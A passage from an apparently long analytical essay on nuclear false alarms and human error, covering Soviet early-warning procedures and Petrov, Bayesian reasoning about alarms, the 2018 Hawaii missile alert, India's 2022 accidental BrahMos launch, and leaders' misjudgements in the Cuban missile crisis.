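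In case the first explosions killed the leadership, the preliminary command also gave a reserve command post authority to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff. Planners in the 1980s discussed making this launch order automatic, an arrangement often called the Dead Hand. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that the idea lacked support and that the system never worked that way.

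Podvig says that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, so he relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He hedges his claim about automatic transmission, and *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list of incidents that gives few sources, contradicts it. According to the list, the satellite alarm never produced a warning at the higher command posts. Petrov's own recollections support Podvig's claim, since he remembered the General Staff calling him to ask for information. If the list is right, Petrov's decision determined whether the warning went any further, though several levels of command would still have had to accept it.

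Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, also played down Petrov's decision, but he described a different safeguard. He told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. On his account, false alarms from both the satellites and the radar might have been enough to start a war, whereas on Podvig's account they would not. Neither man thinks the satellites alone could have caused a launch.

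Podvig's argument is weakest where it relies on leaders following the procedure. He concedes that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. After sending the preliminary command, the leaders could have ordered a launch before anything exploded, and the main protection would have been their willingness to wait. Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, but he gave the people above him a correct assessment when they had less information than he did, and he could not have known how they would act without it. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button", but also that Petrov's call had taken "courage and guts".

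### A demonstration, a stray order and a research rocket

Other Soviet and Russian alarms support Podvig's view that one officer was rarely the only barrier. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran the live computer in training mode, without telling his superiors, to show a senior party official how the system worked. The simulated data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. Test data appeared on NORAD's live screens nearly two years later, but the human error is much clearer in the Soviet case. In March 1979 another Soviet computer processed a calibration trajectory for an American missile as if it were real.

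Neither mistake led the Soviet leadership to begin the retaliation procedure. But an attack is well advanced after seven minutes, and a state that planned to fire on warning would have had to decide before then.

In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the Soviet land-based missiles. One of about thirty centres obeyed, while the rest recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it.

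Twenty-nine centres ignored the false order and one obeyed it, which counts against Petrov's belief that professional soldiers would have followed the machine's warning. Podvig attributes some of the Soviet record to the equipment's poor reputation, since operators who expected malfunctions were quick to suspect one. The same habit could have been disastrous for deterrence, because some of the centres that ignored a false order might also have ignored a real one. The 29 to 1 ratio is also not reassuring where a single unit could do irreparable harm, although in this case the order only raised readiness and the unit that obeyed could not have launched on its own.

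The best-known Russian alarm after Petrov's came on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any that scientists had fired from the site before, which may have added to the confusion.

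The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget, the portable terminal that a Russian leader uses to take part in nuclear decisions. His statement gave the incident its reputation. A speech printed in the Congressional Record (1998) called the incident "a hair-trigger war scare", and Crawshaw (1999), in *150 SECONDS FROM ARMAGEDDON*, wrote that the world had come within two and a half minutes of accidental nuclear war.

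Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the terminal that day. If he is right, the most alarming detail of the 1995 incident came from Yeltsin's misleading account of his own actions. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that he used the terminal, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated it to him the day after the launch. The first press reports were also unreliable. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later. Even if the leaders held a conference, standard procedure would have allowed them only to issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of them doing so.

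### How much one alarm should count

Petrov had to combine the warning on his screen with what he already believed about the chance of an attack. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to do this. It starts from a prior, which is the probability that someone would have given to an attack before the alarm:

chance that the attack is real = (detection rate × prior) ÷ [(detection rate × prior) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − prior))]

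Suppose a warning system detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights. These figures are invented, as nobody has published real ones for Oko. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million such nights there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 95 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. An officer who hears the siren should therefore put the chance of a real attack at only about 1 in 1,000.

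In a severe crisis the prior might be 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such nights there would again be 100 attacks and 95 correct alarms, but only 99 false ones. An alarm from the same equipment would then mean about a 1 in 2 chance of an attack.

Adding a second sensor changes the result a great deal. The table assumes that the two sensors have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
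|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |

In calm times, even two sensors that agree are more likely to be wrong than right. In a crisis, their agreement would convince almost anyone, which is worrying if Dvorkin was right that Soviet leaders waited only for the radars. Independence is also hard to guarantee. Satellites and radars can both correctly detect a research rocket or a missile test, so their agreement proves that something has been launched, but not that it is an attack.

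Better equipment helps less than one might expect. A single alarm in calm times would have even a 50% chance of being real only if the system gave a false alarm no more than about once in 105,000 nights, or 290 years. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* records at least one false warning in every year from 1978 to 1983. The causes include bursts of radio noise from the Sun. In July 1978, the system treated a Chinese test missile as an attack for 25 seconds because programmers had simplified its map of Soviet territory to save computer memory, which left the border in the wrong place.

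The prior is also a belief about another country's intentions, and leaders can get it badly wrong. With the invented error rates, Petrov's even odds after the alarm would imply a prior of about 1 in 100. Someone who shared Ustinov's suspicions might have started with a higher one. Bias or misinformation at the top can therefore make a routine malfunction look like proof of an attack, even if everyone reasons correctly from that prior. Podvig points out that Soviet officers expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which helped them dismiss alarms that came without one. That expectation would not have helped during a crisis like that of 1962, when many people expected an attack. The good record of warning crews in ordinary times is thus weak evidence of how they would perform in a crisis, when it matters most.

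### Minutes to decide

A 49% chance of attack does not by itself justify firing. A country whose weapons can survive an attack can wait for an explosion to confirm it, but leaders who think they must launch their missiles before being hit have to act on whatever probability they have when time runs out.

Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) calls launch on warning the riskiest scenario, because missiles with flight times of 15 to 30 minutes leave leaders only minutes to decide. Petrov waited 23 minutes to be sure he was right. This delay was harmless under the Soviet plan, and waiting was the final test of whether the warning was true. Leaders committed to launch on warning would have had to decide well before he knew.

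The Oko satellites were meant to ease this problem by giving earlier warning. Podvig now argues that they could not have given Soviet leaders any more time to decide, because the country had no forward radars to confirm what the satellites reported. A leader could act on the satellites alone, at great risk, or wait for the home radars and have at most the original 15 minutes. After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently dedicated a satellite over the Atlantic to viewing the American missile fields from a second angle, so that sunlight could not mislead both views at once. This was a sensible repair to the sensors, but it gave leaders no more time to decide.

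The Soviet Union never explained to the United States its preference for waiting, and it is unclear whether Russia has kept it. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In November 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons, without specifying that the attack must be nuclear. Podvig suggests that the wording may be meant to keep adversaries guessing, and he thinks the underlying procedure has probably stayed much the same. But Russia is technically able to launch on warning, and he has no doubt that actually adopting that policy would make false alarms more dangerous.

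The sensors may not be much better than Petrov's. In 2015 Dvorkin said that Russia's warning satellites were not working and that the country relied on radar. RAND, an American research organisation, has since described a scenario in which one Russian satellite with a view of the northern United States detects flares there. The flares could come from missiles, burning oil and gas facilities or sunlight on high clouds. Orbital debris destroys the satellite before its operators can identify the source.

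## Operators' mistakes: the Hawaii missile alert of 2018 and the Indian missile of 2022

Petrov dismissed a machine's false report of missiles, but the false alarm in Hawaii on the morning of 13 January 2018 was a person's mistake. A warning officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency told the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way, although no American satellite or radar had detected a launch. Four years later an Indian air force crew accidentally fired a real missile into Pakistan.

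### A drill that sounded real

Hawaii was the only American state with a ready-made missile alert for mobile phones, and its emergency agency began to practise sending it in September 2017, as tension over North Korea rose. Staff had run through the missile checklist 26 times without trouble, according to the state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018). Six of the drills took place in the eight days before the alert. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ran a separate inquiry, thought this was far above the norm for such agencies.

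*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, by the FCC's James Wiley (2018), describes how the last drill went wrong. The midnight shift's supervisor wanted to test the day shift without notice during the 8 a.m. changeover, because it would be hardest to respond then. The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the departing shift, and so was not in place to oversee it. At about 8:05 the midnight supervisor telephoned the watch centre, posing as US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real launch, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it departed from the agency's script and used the wording of a live alert, including the sentence "this is not a drill".

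The officer at the alert terminal wrote that he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise". He later told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that someone had interrupted the loudspeaker by picking up a telephone receiver, and that he had been "100 percent sure" he was doing the right thing. He opened a menu that listed test and live alerts together and chose the live one. A box appeared with the same question used for tests, whether he was sure he wanted to send "this Alert", and he clicked yes. At 8:07 phones across Hawaii displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

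The other officers had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. A minute later, their colleague's own phone sounded the alert, and they learned what he had done.

### Thirty-eight minutes

By 8:10 the agency's director had told the governor, David Ige, and Pacific Command that the alert was false. The public didn't get a correction through the channels that had carried the alert until 8:45. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Missile attack false alarm in Hawaii raises question*, so the correction came long after a real missile would have landed.

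Confusion caused part of the delay. Oliveira records that at 8:12 a colleague told the officer to cancel the alert, but the officer sat without acting until another colleague took over his mouse and cancelled it. Cancelling only kept the alert from reaching phones and stations that had not yet received it. Staff then contacted county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20. Ige repeated it on Twitter four minutes later, and explained afterwards that he had not known his password.

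The rest of the delay came from having no procedure for correcting a false alert. Staff had to work out which category of emergency message to use, so they called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the alert network. FEMA did not answer the first call. On the second, at 8:30, everyone agreed on the category within 45 seconds, but writing and sending the correction took another 15 minutes.

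Oliveira found that the agency had wrongly believed it needed to consult FEMA before correcting the alert. DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) gives a different account from staff, who told inspectors they had known they needed no permission but had thought it prudent to ask for guidance. The inspectors also found that FEMA had asked a Hawaii official to amend his written account to say that FEMA had given "guidance" rather than "authorization". The new wording was accurate about who held the authority, and it also cleared FEMA of delaying the correction.

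The Hawaii alert frightened many people, but it was hardly a near miss for nuclear war. It went to the public, while the military's own warning channels kept working and showed no launch. Officials told Route Fifty, for its article *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error*, that the military had known within minutes that there was no threat. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, imagined a worse outcome, in which the president saw the alert on his phone and ordered a strike on North Korea. That would have required the president to act on a text message without waiting for the sensor data. His sole authority to order a nuclear strike permits this, but the danger comes more from the command system than from Hawaii's alert.

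### The officer's error and the agency's faults

On the day of the alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) attributed it to human error, and Ige said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", according to Fortune's *Hawaii false missile alert* (2018). Pushing the wrong button would be a slip in Reason's terms, but the officer's own account describes a mistake, because he did what he meant to do but acted on a false belief.

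A slip and a false belief call for different repairs. A clearer menu can help someone who means to send a test but picks the wrong line. DHS OIG mentions such a slip in Monterey Park, California, where the city meant to send a test, sent a live message, and then found that its software had no way to cancel it. An officer who thinks a missile is coming and wants to warn people will still choose the live alert from a clearer menu, and will say yes if asked whether he is sure.

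Wiley cautioned that the FCC could not fully judge the officer's statement because the officer had refused an interview. The officer had an obvious interest in being believed, but he correctly remembered a phrase that should not have been in the recording. The FCC's final report accepted that he had thought the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

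The most important latent fault was that one person could send the alert alone. Nicole McGinnis of the FCC argued in her Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), that requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the false alert, because only one person in the room had misunderstood. This seems right, and a second officer would probably also have caught a slip.

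Officers in Hawaii sent tests and live alerts through the same software with the same login, much as NORAD had once run tests on a computer connected to its live screens. The software was a month old, and many staff thought their training on it was inadequate. The checklist was so vague that each shift carried it out differently. Four posts were vacant. A second state review found that Hawaii had begun testing alerts before it had fully developed its plan for a missile threat, according to the Associated Press' *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*.

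Before the alert, the agency's planners had identified the need for an "all clear" message, and Oliveira thought the long delay would not have happened if the agency had added one in the previous two months. Staff had also asked many questions about the checklist and received no answers.

The officer's record is more disputed. Oliveira wrote that colleagues had worried about him for over ten years and that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The officer called this "unfair and totally false". He said nobody had ever counselled him and he had filled in as a supervisor at least once a week. On the day of the alert, the agency's executive officer had described him as a model employee. Both accounts reflect badly on management. If Oliveira is right, managers gave sole control of a statewide alert to someone his colleagues did not trust, and if the officer is right,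 the agency began to fault his record only when it needed somebody to blame.

The agency dismissed the officer, and its administrator and executive officer resigned. When the dismissed officer first spoke publicly, in early February, neither shift supervisor had faced discipline, although one had played the misleading recording and the other had missed the drill.

Two officers must now validate every alert and test, and a correction message is ready to send. The FCC also advised Hawaii to stop using the phrase "This is not a drill" in its drills. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations* notes that the phrase has particular force in Hawaii, where it was part of the warning of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

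### Putting a number on human error

Engineers who calculate the risk of an accident at a nuclear plant need failure rates for the operators as well as for the pumps and valves. Human reliability analysis tries to estimate the rates for operators. SPAR-H, developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is one of the simpler methods, and *Human Reliability Considerations from the Hawaii Ballistic Missile Alert Event* (Medema, Blackman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the Hawaii alert.

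The analyst breaks the task into steps and decides whether each involves diagnosis (working out what is going on and what to do), action (such as clicking a button), or both. The base error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, such as stress, training and available time, and gives each a multiplier, which is above 1 if the condition makes an error more likely and below 1 if it makes an error less likely. The basic estimate is the base probability multiplied by all eight multipliers.

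If several conditions are bad, this estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more bad conditions:

error probability = (base × product of multipliers) ÷ [base × (product of multipliers − 1) + 1]

An action with a product of 10 has an uncorrected probability of 0.01, which the correction would barely change. With a product of 10,000, the uncorrected figure is 10, and the correction reduces it to 0.91. If a step involves both diagnosis and action, the analyst adds the two probabilities. The analyst also raises the probability of error in a later step if an earlier error makes it more likely.

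Medema and colleagues divided the Hawaii drill into receiving the message, selecting the alert and confirming it. They gave selection and confirmation the same multipliers:

| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 1 | 1 |
| Stress | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | 1 | 1 |
| Experience and training | 10 | 3 |
| Procedures | 20 | 5 |
| Equipment and displays | 50 | 10 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 | 1 |
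| Work processes | 2 | 5 |
| Product | 40,000 | 1,500 |

The multiplier of 50 reflects the contradictory information the officer received. Medema and colleagues report an error probability of 0.99 for diagnosis and 0.43 for action. They call the conditions a worst case and conclude that the error was very likely in the circumstances. They single out training, procedures and the software.

The calculation is less reliable than its two decimal places imply. The action multipliers give 0.60, not the reported 0.43, which results only if the multiplier for stress is left out. The method prescribes adding the two figures for a step with both parts, but 0.99 plus 0.43 is 1.42, which is again impossible as a probability. Medema and colleagues list the two figures separately.

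The multipliers are also matters of judgement, and the analysts chose them already knowing the outcome. They listed the officer's history under fitness for duty, but gave that condition a neutral multiplier of 1 for lack of information and counted his earlier errors under training.

The drill record is a rough check on the action score, because most of the conditions behind that score, such as the poor software and the vague checklist, had presumably affected earlier drills too. If each drill had a 43% chance of failure, the chance of 26 successes in a row would be about 1 in 2 million. Leaving out training, which partly reflects this officer's record, lowers the failure rate to 20%, but the chance of 26 successes is still only about 1 in 330. The diagnosis figure is harder to test because the recording was unusual, although everyone else who heard it understood that it was a drill. The SPAR-H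 scores seem to reflect the right weaknesses but greatly overstate their effect.

Medema and colleagues also acknowledge that the method treats a crew as a single person. In Hawaii, several people in one room held different beliefs about whether a missile was coming, and one of them acted before they had compared those beliefs. SPAR-H also does not account for deliberate decisions, since none of its eight conditions concerns what the person wants. It can estimate the chance that an officer will misread a warning, but not the chance that a leader who understands the danger will order an attack anyway, or that a crew will see a warning and choose to ignore it.

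### A missile lands in Pakistan

An officer involved in India's accidental launch has alleged that kind of disregard. On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force unit fired an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile developed jointly by India and Russia that can carry a nuclear warhead. According to BW Businessworld's *Commanding officer, others to blame for accidentally firing BrahMos missile into Pakistan*, the launch happened during an exercise under inspection, and the missile crashed near the city of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It damaged some civilian property but killed nobody.

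Two days later India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022) and announced an inquiry. In August the air force said three officers had caused the launch by not following standard procedure. The government dismissed all three (TRT World, *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*).

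More details emerged because one of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In a reply reported by The Economic Times, the air force said the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box on the mobile launcher. The convoy commander should have made sure they were disconnected before the vehicle moved.

The connectors made a launch possible, but apparently someone still had to carry it out. Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst who thinks India released its findings selectively, quotes a passage in which the air force faults the crew for not stopping the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act of launching". The passage also says the crew knew that the connectors were attached. It is less clear why anyone would go through the steps of a launch during an inspection. One possible explanation is that they were simulating a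 launch on a live system.

Sharma says in his defence that he was an engineering officer who trained people in maintenance, and that others were responsible for operations. He also says the inquiry gave him no chance to defend himself, according to *IAF officer approaches Delhi High Court against defence ministry, Air Force Chief* (Basu, 2023). He accused an air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding pop-up warnings and a bright red notice about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force replied that the air commodore had not been responsible for the unit's operations, and that Sharma had watched from inside the launcher and could have prevented the launch.

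If Sharma is right about the warnings, the launch involved a violation and not just an oversight. Either way, the safeguards relied heavily on the crew, who were supposed to unplug the connectors and, by Sharma's account, heed the warnings. Hawaii similarly relied on one officer to check his own actions.

Pakistan did not retaliate, but it demanded to know what safeguards India had against accidental launches and asked for a joint investigation. It repeated the request after the dismissals and rejected India's "purported closure" of the matter, according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

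TRT World attributes the calm to the absence of casualties. The number of missiles probably helped too, since a single unarmed missile is an even less plausible start to a war than the five on Petrov's screen. Speed may also have mattered, because a supersonic missile covers 124 kilometres in about six minutes at most, which left Pakistan's leaders little time to respond before it landed. Afterwards they could see that it had done little damage and no others had followed. India's public admission came two days later, so it may have helped to settle the dispute but cannot explain why Pakistan held back at first.

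The missile carried no warhead, which was a real safeguard, but where it landed was a matter of luck. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reported that the Indian government later told the court the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation". That is plausible, especially if the missile had hit a crowded town during a crisis, but the government was defending the dismissals and so had a strong reason to stress the accident's seriousness.

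### When the official cause changes

India first attributed the launch to a technical failure, then just over five months later to human error. The first account may have been an honest guess, but it was also convenient, because a malfunction implies no hostile intent and puts no officer at fault. However, it raised the possibility that other missiles had the same defect, which was close to what Pakistan was asking about. Blaming three officers addressed that worry by implying that the weapon was sound and the people responsible were gone.

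The government dismissed them under a doctrine called the President's pleasure. Sharma claims it did so solely to avoid the procedure the air force must follow to dismiss someone for misconduct.

In Hawaii, the emphasis shifted from one man pressing the wrong button to the agency's procedures and software. The agency first attributed the alert to human error and ruled out hacking, which protected confidence in the equipment. The officer, who had the opposite interest, blamed "a system failure" and said he had followed his training, according to The Week's *The Hawaii false alarm worker was '100 percent' sure*.

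The Indian inquiry's explanation may be true even if India had a motive for giving it. The inquiry heard 16 witnesses, and its finding that the connectors were attached is specific and would be odd to invent. But Medema and colleagues are right that outsiders should check any finding that points strongly to one person, in case that person is a scapegoat for wider problems. The FCC did this in Hawaii, and the joint investigation that Pakistan wanted could have done it for the BrahMos.

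The timing of the official account also affects counts of accidents by cause. Someone compiling a list in April 2022 would have classed the BrahMos launch as a technical failure, and by September would have had to reclassify it as human error.

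## The Cuban missile crisis: misjudgement by leaders who were not mad

The mistakes that mattered most in October 1962 were made by national leaders, whereas the officers who made the mistakes in Hawaii and India had no power to start a war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and President John F. Kennedy both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, both had capable advisers, and neither was mad. Kennedy took strong medication for a chronic illness, but there is little sign that it affected his judgement that month. The two men still came closer to nuclear war than any leaders before them and probably any since.

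### Hidden missiles

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send medium-range nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida, without telling the Americans. He meant to reveal them in November, when they would be ready to fire and the American congressional elections would be over. More than 40,000 troops had to cross the Atlantic and build launch sites without anyone noticing. Khrushchev's deputy Anastas Mikoyan doubted that this was possible, but officers who had surveyed the island reported that palm trees would hide the missiles. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites.

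Khrushchev had understandable reasons for the deployment. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles, and Cuba had good cause to fear the United States, which had backed a failed invasion in 1961 and then begun a covert campaign called Operation Mongoose. According to the National Security Archive, the first declassified Mongoose files supported the Soviet and Cuban claim that the missiles were sent because of fear of another invasion. Khrushchev's error was to adopt a plan that depended entirely on secrecy, apparently without working out what he would do if the missiles were discovered.

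The Americans had misjudged Khrushchev too. In September, US intelligence analysts concluded in an official estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, because it had never taken such a risk outside its own territory.

When Kennedy met his advisers on 16 October, most of them favoured an air strike, and he leaned towards one too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large one. Doubts grew over the next few days. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, a strike would kill Soviet soldiers, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, disliked the resemblance to Pearl Harbor. The president chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine and announced on 22 October. If he had had to decide as quickly as a president responding to a missile warning, he might well have ordered the strike.

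Kennedy and his advisers did not know what nuclear weapons an invasion force would have faced in Cuba. Soviet nuclear warheads were there from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). About 100 of them were for tactical weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for use against troops and ships. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, did not learn this until 1992. A Soviet commander named Beloborodov said of using such weapons that "only madmen could unleash a nuclear war". In an invasion, Soviet troops would have had to show that restraint while American aircraft were bombing them.

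### 27 October

By Saturday 27 October the two leaders were exchanging offers, but American forces were preparing to invade and the Joint Chiefs were again recommending a strike. That day a U-2 took off from Alaska to detect Soviet nuclear tests by collecting air samples near the North Pole. The northern lights kept its pilot, Charles Maultsby, from navigating by the stars, and he strayed over the far east of the Soviet Union.

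Soviet fighters took off to intercept Maultsby, and American fighters took off to bring him home. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), point out that the American fighters carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles because standard alert procedures required it. Nobody in Washington had decided to send nuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska before the two groups of fighters could meet. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

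Over Cuba, a Soviet crew shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval after failing to reach their commander. Kennedy's advisers read the shootdown as a deliberate escalation by the Kremlin. Pauly and McDermott describe this as a common error, first identified by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which leaders see an adversary as united and in control even though they know their own government is divided and disorderly. Earlier that week the advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, the United States would attack the battery responsible, but Kennedy held back. An attack would have punished Khrushchev for something he had not ordered, and the Soviet deaths would probably have outnumbered the single American one.

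On the Sunday morning, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. According to Scott Sagan, someone had run a tape simulating such an attack just as a satellite came over the horizon. Officers established that the alarm was false when nothing exploded near Tampa. Test data had caused a false warning during a real crisis, 17 years before NORAD's alarm of 1979.

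### The submarine B-59

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that had left northern Russia for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers and aircraft hunted the submarines and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. Washington had told Moscow what the signals meant, but the explanation seems never to have reached the submarine crews.

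Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59 and described the voyage in a 1997 conference talk, now published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The compartments were about 50°C, and over 60°C near the diesel engines. Carbon dioxide had reached several times the normal limit, drinking water was short, and sailors were fainting. For several days the explosions had echoed through the hull. The submarines had unreliable contact with headquarters and followed the crisis mainly through fragments of American public radio.

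B-59's batteries ran down, and on the night of 27 October it had to surface among American ships. Arkhipov said that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, dazzled the men on it with searchlights and fired cannon. The submarine's instructions allowed it to use conventional weapons if it came under armed attack, so its response depended heavily on whether the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought this was one.

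The witnesses disagree about what Savitsky did next. Arkhipov said that Savitsky physically could not give any order because of the glare, and that once he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov conceded only that a captain in that position could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive. He did not mention a nuclear order or anything he had done himself.

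Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit aboard B-59, said that Savitsky ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still underwater, then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that Savitsky gave the order on the surface, believing that war had begun. In Ketov's account, Savitsky also called for an urgent dive, but he could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

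None of these accounts is fully reliable. Arkhipov was the only one of the men quoted here who saw what happened on the tower, but he was angry that the story had come out and considered it a plot to discredit the Soviet armed forces. Orlov and two other officers who support the story of the order were below deck, and Ketov was not aboard. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 leaves out the incident. Savitsky most likely gave an order in panic and withdrew it within minutes. The evidence for what Arkhipov did is weaker, since the most detailed account of his intervention comes from a man on a different submarine, fifty years later.

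At a 2002 conference in Havana, Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that only a third officer's intervention had stopped the attack. The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) goes further by describing a refusal, but in the testimony above nobody asks Arkhipov to fire.

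Before B-59 could fire, the torpedo officer would have had to receive and obey the order, and the crew would have had to ready and aim the weapon. But these safeguards all depended on exhausted men in one overheated submarine who shared the same false impression of events on the surface, and Savitsky was delayed partly by a blocked stairway.

### Biases that help the hawk

Savitsky had been under extreme physical stress for days. Khrushchev and Kennedy had not, so if psychology explains their misjudgements it must be the psychology of ordinary people. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently discovered make people more suspicious and aggressive in a conflict than an objective observer would be. A leader who listens to a hawk and a dove will therefore tend to find the hawk more persuasive than the arguments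 deserve. They list seven such biases:

| Bias | Effect in a conflict |
|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Each side overrates its own strength and its control over events |
| Fundamental attribution error | A rival's hostile acts seem to come from its character, not its circumstances |
| Illusion of transparency | Leaders assume that others can see what they intend |
| Loss aversion | Giving something up hurts more than gaining its equivalent pleases |
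| Risk-seeking in losses | The losing side gambles when it would do better to settle |
| Pseudo-certainty | Leaders plan for the worst case as if it were certain |
| Reactive devaluation | An offer looks worse because the enemy made it |

The classic experiment on the attribution error also concerned Cuba. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro and asked them to rate each writer's true opinion from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). Students who believed the writers had chosen their side rated the pro-Castro writers at about 60 and the anti-Castro writers at about 17. Other students were told that the writers had been assigned a side, which made the essays almost worthless as evidence of opinion, but they still gave ratings of about 44 and 23. Kahneman and Renshon call the difference between the two groups of students minor,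 but the gap between pro-Castro and anti-Castro ratings was about half as large in the second group, so those students did allow for the writers' circumstances, though not nearly enough.

Many Americans in 1962 similarly saw the missiles as proof of Soviet aggressiveness and gave little thought to what their own government had been doing to Cuba.

Kahneman and Renshon cite a wargame as evidence of overconfidence. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues ran it in 2006 with paid volunteers from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. The players first predicted how they would rank against the others, then chose in each of six rounds whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Most were too optimistic, especially those who attacked without provocation, although this last effect was statistically significant only among men. The players could win a bonus, but they were not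 making decisions for a real country.

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) identifies four biases that seem especially dangerous in nuclear decisions, the first of which is overconfidence. Weather forecasters learn to judge the chance of rain because they find out the next day whether they were right, but leaders get almost no such practice with nuclear crises.

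The second is the planning fallacy, or expecting a plan to go faster and better than similar plans have gone. McDermott cites Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, who in one study asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55 or 56. The study was of students rather than political leaders, but Khrushchev's belief that he could hide an army in Cuba until November looks like the same mistake.

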